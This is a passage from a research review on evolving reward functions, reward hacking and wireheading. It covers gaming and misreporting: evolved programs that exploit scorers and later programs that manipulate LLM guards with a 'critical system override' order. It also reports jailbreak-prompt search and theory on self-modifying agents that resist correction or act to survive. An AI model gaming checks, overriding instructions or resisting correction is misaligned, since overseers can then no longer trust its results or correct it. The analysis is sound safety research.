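The results so far are mathematical and assume that agents already know how to play. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested whether rewards for cooperation evolve among agents that have to learn. Five agents at a time played one of two grid games for 1,000 steps, and each apple an agent collected was worth 1.

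In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in an aquifer elsewhere on the map, and they stop growing once the waste passes a critical level. Each episode starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so some agent has to leave the field and clean the aquifer, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but a patch never recovers if the group picks every apple in it. In both games, agents can also punish free-riders by "tagging" them, which lowers the tagger's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

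Each agent learned from its apples and tagging penalties plus an evolved term:

$$R_i = E_i + \mathbf{v}^{\top}\max(0,\; \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{d})$$

- $E_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ gets from the game itself.
- $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first.
- $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are the weights of a very small neural network, the reward network. They contain fourteen numbers in all, and these are what evolves.

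In the main version, the number for player $j$ is a fading total of its recent game reward:

$$e_j^t = 0.975\, e_j^{t-1} + E_j^t$$

An apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The network can turn another player's recent success into a reward or a penalty and can also respond to differences between players.

The outer loop evolved a population of 50 agents by copying and mutating those with the highest running average of game reward (apples minus tagging penalties). The evolved reward term did not count towards fitness, so a reward network could not spread just by giving its agent large rewards. Successful agents also passed on what they had learned, whereas newborns in Kanagawa and Doya's world had to learn from scratch.

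Wang and colleagues compared two ways of forming groups. Random matching drew five agents from the population at random. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. They also tested a setup in which the reward networks formed a separate population. In each episode, all five players shared one reward network from this population, but each had its own policy. Policies evolved according to each player's own game reward, and the shared reward networks evolved according to the group's total.

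| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as above | Same as above |
| One per agent | Random | No better than with none | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One per group | Random | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

The scores are totals for the five players. Wang and colleagues give exact figures only for the baseline in the first row. Its Harvest score of 400 is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The shared network also matched a reward that earlier researchers designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality.

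When agents with their own reward networks met at random (third row), the networks tended to become selfish, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, assortative matching did not help agents without a reward network (second row). A likely reason is that an agent's behaviour in one episode affects which partners it gets in the next, but its learning algorithm only optimises reward within the current episode. Fitness is averaged over many episodes, so evolution can favour a reward network that rewards cleaning now because cleaning brings better partners later.

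In terms of Hamilton's rule, the shared reward network sets relatedness, $r$, to 1 for reward functions. Every player in the group has the same network, so a selfish network can't exploit a generous one in the same episode. It can only outcompete a generous network if its own group collects more apples, and a group of selfish agents collects few.

The networks that evolved in this condition differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in $\mathbf{v}$ ended close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from overusing the apples. The weights in $\mathbf{W}$ were positive but otherwise arbitrary, as one would expect when partners change at random and there is no reason to weight one player differently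 from another.

A second version of the inputs used each player's expected future reward instead of its recent reward. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because the expectations are useless until the agents have learned to predict their rewards. In Harvest it also led to more tagging and less equal scores.

### Signals of cooperation and how to fake them

Assortative matching depends on knowing who cooperates. Biologists call one version of this a green beard. It is a gene, or several closely linked genes, that gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them recognise and help others who have it. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that selection favours a mutant that shows the sign without helping, because it receives help without losing fitness by giving it. Once such cheats are common, the sign no longer predicts help, so $r$ and the advantage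 of helping both fall towards zero.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by computing the signal themselves. In Cleanup, the matching program counted how many steps of the last episode an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it measured how far the agent's score fell below the group's average. Agents had no separate signal to display, so they could not advertise cooperation while doing something else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that honest signals of this kind are not normally available in such games, so they developed the shared network.

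Even these measures of cooperation are imperfect. An agent that is bad at finding apples scores below average in Harvest and so ranks as a cooperator, even though it has shown no restraint. The agents also knew one another's game rewards exactly, so the results for evolved cooperation so far apply only to agents that cannot hide how well they are doing. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise or deception in future work.

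### A reward built from relatedness

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* starts from Hamilton's rule and writes it into the reward. An agent's genotype is a short list of numbers, and $h_{ij}$ is the fraction of positions at which the genotypes of agents $i$ and $j$ match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by similarity:

$$r_i^{*} = P_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, P_j$$

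Two agents with the genotypes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each values the other's payoff at $h = 3/4$ of its own. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by $c = 1$ and raises the other's by $b = 2$, it changes the helper's reward by −1 + ¾ × 2 = +0.5, and both agents should learn to cooperate. In general, helping increases an agent's reward when $hb > c$.

The first experiment used 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played the prisoner's dilemma against every other. Agents could tell their opponents apart and learned a separate response to each, but they could not see genotypes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded $c/b$, but they all defected when their rewards included only their own payoffs.

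In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart and responded to all of them in the same way. They lived in eight communities of eight agents with identical genotypes, and each agent had nine connections on average. Cooperation was more common when there were few connections between communities and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. Fewer agents cooperated without the similarity term, but some still did.

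These experiments use a reward written by hand, so they contain only inner learning. No agent reproduced, and no genotype became more or less common, because the world with births and deaths has been planned but not built. The agreement with Hamilton's rule therefore shows that simple learners can follow a reward that has the rule built in. The experiments do not test whether selection would produce such a reward.

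### Language models in place of evolving agents

Two studies from 2026 use language models as the members of a simulated society. The studies evolve different things, but neither evolves a reward function.

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a band of hunter-gatherers who can collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. A written prompt gives each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even when others exploit them. Reciprocal agents help those who treat others in the same way, kin-focused agents help only their family, and selfish agents help nobody. Children inherit their parent's type without mutation, so no new type can appear and only the share of each type in the population evolves.

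Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows in how many runs a type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types, two rounds of talk per step | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk per step | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

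Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. The overall results give this some support, since universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. But when food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones, and kin-focused agents did best. Each of the other settings had four runs, with two founders per type, so a few unlucky hunts could change the ranking.

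The definition of selfishness also affects the result. Selfish agents have children but never feed them, in a world where newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent. They therefore fail partly because they neglect their young, which is little evidence about whether exploiting unrelated agents is an advantage. Zhou and colleagues recognise that a selfish type that cared for its own young would be almost the same as the kin-focused type.

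The theory that hidden preferences favour selfishness assumes random meetings between strangers. These agents lived in a small group, talked, and remembered what others had done, so the success of universal agents when types were hidden may not contradict it. Selfish agents soon revealed themselves by robbing and fighting. When food was scarce and types were visible, they also attacked one another as rivals. These behaviours come from a language model's portrayal of a selfish person, so they may reflect its training text as much as any evolutionary pressure.

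Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written rules. Their agents are six copies of a language model, in two teams, on a grid of 6 by 6 squares. Each team gathers materials for a building project. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has contributed least, so only two can remain after 40 turns. A constitution, a list of rules in plain English, tells the agents how to behave. Another copy of the same model rewrites the constitutions, and the program keeps those with a high stability score:

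$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

$P$ is how much of the projects the teams complete, $V$ is the fraction of agents alive at the end, and $C$ is the frequency of attacks and thefts. Because the Overseer removes four of the six agents, $S$ cannot exceed 0.6.

| Constitution | Score | Project completion | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
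| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The search started from the sabotage constitution and ran for 30 rounds. The first of the seven evolved rules requires agents to immediately deposit any material their team needs. Others require them to share surplus material, to broadcast only when they find a rich site, and not to attack or steal unless someone attacks them first. Agents with the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules spent most of their turns announcing what they were about to do.

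Kumar and colleagues say the search had no explicit guidance towards cooperation, but the score subtracts points for conflict, and the rewriting model receives both the conflict rate and the score. The comparison with Claude is also uneven, because Claude's prompt described the game without the scoring formula, whereas the search received scores after every trial.

The score selected for productivity more than for kindness. Survival added the same 0.1 to the score of every constitution except the sabotage one, so nearly all of the evolved rules' lead came from project completion. One constitution, "Altruistic Helper", scored only 0.22 because agents gave materials to each other instead of depositing them. The second evolved rule is for each agent to keep its contributions above those of its lowest-contributing teammate, so that the Overseer removes someone else.

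### How much did evolution contribute?

Only Wang and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of evolution from the effect of who meets whom. The same fourteen reward parameters evolved under random and assortative matching. In Cleanup, they produced no improvement with random matching and very high scores with assortative matching. Cooperation could therefore evolve only if the designers chose a form of matching, or a shared network, under which selection favored rewards that made agents cooperate. But assortative matching also failed without an evolved reward, and evolution found different rewards for Cleanup and Harvest without the designers specifying that they would be needed.

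Kumar and colleagues similarly gave all agents the same constitution and scored the society as a whole, so a selfish constitution could never exploit a cooperative one in the same society. Zhou and colleagues gave agents more freedom to choose whom to hunt with and whom to avoid, but the researchers wrote the moral types themselves.

Without a designer, a population would have to produce its own matching. Wang and Wu analyse this case mathematically, with agents that are free to leave a partner for a better one. Agents that care only about the pair's total payoff can lose out, because they accept a bad share of it. One type that does well puts the joint payoff first and its own share second, but it can fail when agents cannot see each other's types. A parochial type, which values only interactions with its own kind and maximises the joint payoff within them, succeeds whether or not types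 are visible. The proof assumes that agents lose nothing by looking for a new partner, and that an agent's preferences depend on its partner's true type even when that type is hidden.

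## At which points can an evolved reward function be hacked?

A system that evolves rewards has two optimisation loops, and reward hacking can occur in either. In the inner loop, a policy can exploit the evolved reward function by collecting reward through behaviour that does little for fitness. In the outer loop, evolution can favour a reward function whose agents score well on the fitness measure in a way nobody wanted. Wireheading is a third possibility, but only where an agent can reach the source of its own reward.

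During a search, selection works against reward functions that agents exploit, because those agents have low fitness. This protection ends with the search. Metoyer added his free reset only after his search had ended, so nothing removed the reward functions that made it attractive. Selection also offers no protection when a reward function exploits the fitness measure, since its agents then have high fitness. In a mild case from the Pong experiments of Muszyński and colleagues, the all-zero reward function won on points lost, and its agents never learned to play.

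### Which reward functions are safe to optimise?

A search could close the opening in the inner loop if it found a reward function that no policy can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), examined when such reward functions exist. Take an environment, a set of policies $\Pi$, and two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$, for example an evolved reward and one that captures the designer's aim. $J_1(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average under $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ is the same under $R_2$. The pair is hackable if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

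$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a hackable pair if the policy set $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that an agent that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ does better by $R_1$ and worse by $R_2$. If $\Pi$ contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and an improvement by one reward function is never a loss by the other.

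Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would be better off with the other two clean. The pair of reward functions, the owner's and the robot's, is therefore hackable. If the robot gets 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

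That proviso matters because many learning agents choose their actions probabilistically. Suppose a robot could either clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, or clean the attic 50% of the time and always clean the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the robot's reward function (0.6 versus 0.5), but the second scores higher on the owner's (1.5 versus 0.6), so the same two reward functions are hackable once such policies are allowed.

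The main theorem generalises this. It applies if $\Pi$ contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it slightly. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only in two cases:

- They are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in $\Pi$ in the same order.
- At least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in $\Pi$ the same total.

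The proof rests on the fact that total reward is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, the expected discounted number of times that an agent with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy earns more as its visit counts move in that direction. Within an open set of policies, small changes to the policy can shift the visit counts in any direction that the environment allows. If two reward functions point in different directions, some shift is a hack because it increases the reward from one and decreases the reward from the other. Hacking is impossible only if both point in the same direction or if one has no direction, meaning that every policy earns the same reward under it.

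The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It still holds when only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each of these sets contains an open set. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in their visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

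However, Skalse and colleagues note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking," and the hungry-thirsty world of Singh and colleagues is an example. Fitness there counts only steps without hunger, but the reward function that led to the highest fitness in the search also penalises thirst. It gives about −0.014 per step to an agent that stands at the water and never eats, and about −0.049 to one that eats once every 1,000 steps and is thirsty for almost all the others. The agent that never eats gets more reward despite having no fitness, so the pair of reward and fitness functions is hackable. Agents with this reward function still learned to eat, because eating regularly brings far more reward than either of these policies.

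An outer loop cannot make a reward function safe by selecting for unhackability. If the designer's aim is itself a reward function of this kind, any non-trivial evolved reward is either equivalent to it or hackable. Selection can still find a reward function whose bad policies a particular learner does not reach in the time available, but a stronger learner, longer training or a new action may bring those policies within reach. In a multi-agent simulation, which policies count as hacks also changes as the other agents change. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

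### How selection favours errors in the score

The outer loop can be hacked through errors in the fitness measure, because a search tends to select candidates whose errors raise their scores. Suppose each candidate reward function has a true value, meaning how well it serves the designer's aim, and the search selects candidates using only a score equal to that value plus a random error. The true values and the errors are each normally distributed across candidates, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

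The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of $n$ candidates has an expected score of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winning score is error:

$$\text{overstatement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2}\, m_n = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

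With 10 candidates, $m_n$ is 1.54 and the winner's score overstates its true value by about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, $m_n$ is 3.24 and the overstatement is about 2.3. The search still works in this case because the winner's true value rises by the same amount.

A real case comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Researchers used it to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a large early gain in a search over about 2,500 designs probably came from chance, because some random seeds suited the scoring formula. The final design had a lower test error than a standard attention probe, the kind the search started from (2.53% against 3.53%),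 but the improvement was smaller than the search's own scores had suggested.

The researchers reduced the noise by scoring each design with several random seeds. In the worked example, averaging four independent measurements would halve the standard deviation of the error and cut the overstatement for the best of 1,000 designs from 2.3 to 0.7.

A bug in the simulation behaves differently. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug and so gets a higher score than any honest candidate. The chance that a search meets at least one exploit in $n$ independent trials is

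$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

This is about 10% for 100 trials and 63% for 1,000. To compare the two examples, suppose also that scores are otherwise exact and that an exploit has a true value of 0, the same as the average candidate.

| Candidates tried | Random error: winner's score | Random error: winner's true value | Bug: chance that an exploit wins | Bug: winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
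| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

A longer search keeps finding better candidates when the scoring error is random, but with the bug, the winner's actual performance improves at first and then collapses, even though its score never falls. Measuring repeatedly doesn't help, because the bug is there every time. Searches for reward functions are large enough for this to matter. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions in the boxes world, and a search of that size has about a 66% chance of finding an exploit that one candidate in 50,000 uses.

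The bug is an extreme example of a heavy-tailed error, which is very large much more often than a normally distributed error would be. When errors have heavy tails and true values do not, the top scores consist almost entirely of error. If the errors in the first example followed a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the largest of 1,000 errors would exceed 459 half the time. True values would rarely exceed 3, so the highest-scoring candidate would be little better than one picked at random.

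Evolved programs have exploited scoring errors. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) evolved programs that place 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid result was about 2.636, but without a check for exploits, the search recorded scores above 10 billion.

### How one exploit takes over a population

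The bug example treats each trial as independent, but evolution builds new candidates from old ones. Once a candidate with an exploit reaches the top of the ranking, it becomes a parent, and its descendants can inherit the exploit.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. In their setup, the population is split into five "islands" that evolve separately, each with at most five programs. The search picks a parent from the top 20% by score 70% of the time, and on a full island the top 20% is one program. A top-scoring exploit would therefore be the parent of about 70% of a full island's new programs. The search also copies top programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs, so the exploit could spread.

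*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) analyses 600 runs of evolutionary program search across five tasks and three search methods. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput, but the scorer did not check that a schedule included all of them, and some programs scheduled only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score.

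Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with the exploit as their best program. But researchers usually report the best result of many runs, so three were enough to distort the comparison. One search method appeared to beat programs that a model had written independently, without evolution, by a factor of 5.06. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted only complete schedules, the factor fell to 1.02. They found faults in the scorers for three of the five tasks:

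| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program had the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | Schedules with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a network broadcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a network broadcast | Plans that understate their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
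| Circle packing | No invalid results | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | No invalid results | 0 of 120 |

These systems evolve programs, not reward functions, so the figures do not carry over directly, but the outer loop works the same way. A reward function can exploit the fitness measure only indirectly, through what its agents learn to do.

### What the exploits look like

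Evolution exploited fitness measures long before language models were used to write mutations. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, recalls that Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by rewarding forward motion, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over forwards. Researchers usually patch the fitness measure and try again. Lehman notes that they often leave such failures out of their publications, so the published cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

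Reports from AlphaEvolve's users suggest that reward hacking is still common. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues describe how 11 mathematicians used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. They call reward hacking a frequent failure but give no rate. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but it controls what the function receives. Another user found that a program had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

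Some exploits rely on cases that the evaluator handles incorrectly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the evaluator counted a missing answer as a success. Counting missing answers as failures fixed this.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as with no compression, because the evaluator did not check how much a program kept. The researchers added that check, but a program from a later run exploited code that the search was not supposed to change.

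*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the cases closest to a simulated society. In one game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that was told not to reveal it. The programs found questions that led the model to quote the function in its answer, and the best programs did this fastest. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but the model often answered difficult questions wrongly, which made the score noisier.

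In another puzzle, programs questioned three guards to find a prize of $110, and cheap language models again played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee the prize if the guards follow their rules, but these earned only $83 on average because the models could not reliably answer such convoluted questions. Later programs manipulated the guards instead. The final one announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The score counted the money correctly, and the flaw was in the simulated guards. A search for reward functions in such a world would favour those that reward manipulating the guards over those that reward reasoning.

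### Which checks help?

Experiments can be checked for possible exploits before the search begins. Bäuerle and colleagues used a critique agent, a language model with a list of known exploits, to review each experiment during setup. It caught common exploits and users found it helpful, but others still emerged often during the runs. The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence that such tools work. A list of past exploits is also least useful against the unexpected ones that evolution tends to find.

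Designers can also restrict the evolving system's access to its evaluator. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can improve the software around an agent. The models can read validation scores and the expected answers, but they can write only to their own workspace, and the scoring code runs outside it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends hiding the scoring code from the model. It also recommends checking that a program has not changed protected code, running it twice on the same input, and testing the winning program on data that the search did not use.

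Each of these measures blocks a particular way of hacking the reward function. Running a program twice catches one that succeeds by luck, but the broadcast plans with understated costs showed the same error every time Oved and colleagues re-ran them. The team detected the error only by comparing the plans with the real network. Testing on new data will not expose a fault either if the same evaluator scores the results.

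A more ambitious approach is to check every candidate before it can become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues had a second agent read each program and exclude those that exploited the evaluator. They tested this on circle packing with two models, with and without access to a database of past trials, and ran each condition twice.

| Model that wrote the programs | Access to past trials | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
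|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The check flagged exploits only in the stronger model's candidates, which suggests that the problem grows as the model writing the candidates becomes more capable. The reviewer was always the weaker model, though, so it may have missed subtle exploits. With the check, the stronger model's best valid result was the same or slightly lower, so the scores do not support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that the check improved its results. The exploits also did not ruin the unchecked searches, although the warning about parent selection suggests they would. For the weaker model, the check used part of the budget without finding any exploits, and scores were lower.

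The check did give the researchers a final score they could believe. Without it, they excluded every score above 3, a cut-off they could set only because they knew that good solutions score about 2.6. Someone who evolves reward functions for a new task usually doesn't know what good solutions score.

The evaluator made a larger difference. Oved and colleagues also included circle packing, and none of their 120 runs on it ended with an exploit, because their evaluator checked that each result was valid. Ishibashi and colleagues' agents could also read and edit files in a workspace that contained the evaluation code, which may have given them more ways to cheat.

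Mathematics allows the strictest check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a smaller upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow with their size. After the search, the researchers rounded the best solution to fractions and recalculated everything in exact arithmetic, rounding each logarithm so that the result could not look better than it was. An error in the search's scoring therefore could not carry over into the final result. This check is possible because the aim is itself a mathematical statement. A designer who wants agents to treat others well has no such statement to verify, and must judge the winning reward function by how agents behave in further tests, which can share the faults of the original simulation.

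## Would an agent that can change its own reward just set it to the maximum?

Wireheading is simpler than any of the exploits described so far, because the agent only has to set its reward to the maximum and leave it there. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food (Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*).

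The simulated agents in the earlier sections could not set their own rewards. Even Bailey's RULE changes rewards by a formula that the Ents cannot edit. The question matters for more capable agents that gain access to their own code, and for systems whose reward changes while the agent is learning.

### The argument for yes

Africa and Ting prove a simple version. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a tampering action is always available and always brings a reward of 1. Honest actions bring at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, an agent that tampers forever collects

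$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

No policy can collect more reward than tampering forever. An agent that works honestly for one step and then tampers gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ less than it would get by tampering from the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, tampering forever yields 100, one step of work followed by tampering yields at most 99.8, and honest work forever yields at most 80. The result holds for every discount factor below 1, so making the agent more patient does not remove the incentive to tamper.

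The proof is sound, but it assumes an agent that chooses whatever maximizes the total reward it will receive. Agents can be built in other ways, and training may produce yet another kind.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues study agents that, with every action, both do something in the world and choose the utility function they will have from then on. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. It serves as the reward function, and in ordinary reinforcement learning it returns the last reward received.

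Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The designer wants it to win, but a bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of its options. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at the present step $t$, and $h_k$ the history up to a later step $k$. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

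$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right] \qquad V_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use the one they have now. The label under $\mathbb{E}$ shows which policy the agent expects to follow later. "Present" means that it expects to keep acting as it does now, and "actual" means that it accounts for how a modification will change its behaviour.

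For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the original utility function gives good chess an average of 0.5 per step, but gives 0.1 to the careless play of an agent with the constant function.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | Uses it |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 50 | 10.4 | Refuses |

The 10.4 consists of one more good move, worth 0.5, and careless play after that.

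The theorems generalise this pattern. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than switching to a utility function that always returns 1. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its constant utility, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such a "survival agent" could be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. An ignorant agent values every self-modification the same as no modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

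The realistic agent has no incentive to wirehead because it would judge a switch to the constant function by its present standard, which counts only chess results. An agent that is content with any move will lose games, so it would count the switch as a loss. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals for this reason. Everitt and colleagues show that the argument holds only if the agent both foresees what a modification will do and judges the result by its present goals.

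This protects the utility function but not its inputs. If the function returns the last reward received, a realistic agent can still gain by tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of tampering, which their theorems don't cover. Africa and Ting's proof therefore still applies to a realistic agent whose goal is the incoming reward.

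A realistic agent will also resist correction if the designer made a mistake in its original utility function. It may turn off any process that changes its goals as it learns. If it understood a system that evolves rewards within its lifetime, like the online method of Sorg and colleagues, it would have a reason to disable that system.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Everitt and colleagues define their agents as maximising a stated quantity. A trained agent has only been shaped by past rewards and may not aim at future ones. Byrnes makes this point in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a forum essay about agents that plan with a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. The agent uses this estimate to choose a plan, and the reward function gives a reward only after the agent has acted.

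Byrnes gives the example that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. On his account, the brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but the learned value function rates taking it as bad, and people act on the value function. Some people even turn down part of their own reward to match the value function. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

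Byrnes does not find this reassuring. Avoiding the drug seems wise to the person who avoids it, but the programmer of an artificial agent is in the position of the reward function's author. If the agent can edit that function to suit its learned preferences, the programmer can no longer easily predict what it will try to do. For example, it might remove a reward for obedience.

The example also depends on avoiding the drug in the first place. Consider a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Working normally brings it a reward of 0.5 per step, so it values working at 50. A lever raises its reward to 1 for a single step and changes nothing else. The agent's estimate for the lever starts at zero, so it pulls the lever only when it explores at random. Each pull moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. After 44 pulls the estimate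 passes 50, and the agent then pulls the lever by choice. Simple learners that explore at random are therefore likely to wirehead if they can, while an agent that foresees the effect and dislikes it may never start.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes the same danger in general terms. The longer training continues, the more closely an agent's desires fit the reward function, including its errors. Wireheading is a special case of this. Stopping the training of desires early might prevent it, but he considers a single cut-off for all desires too crude. Both essays argue from how brains seem to work, and neither tests the idea on artificial agents.

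### How would a wireheader fare under selection?

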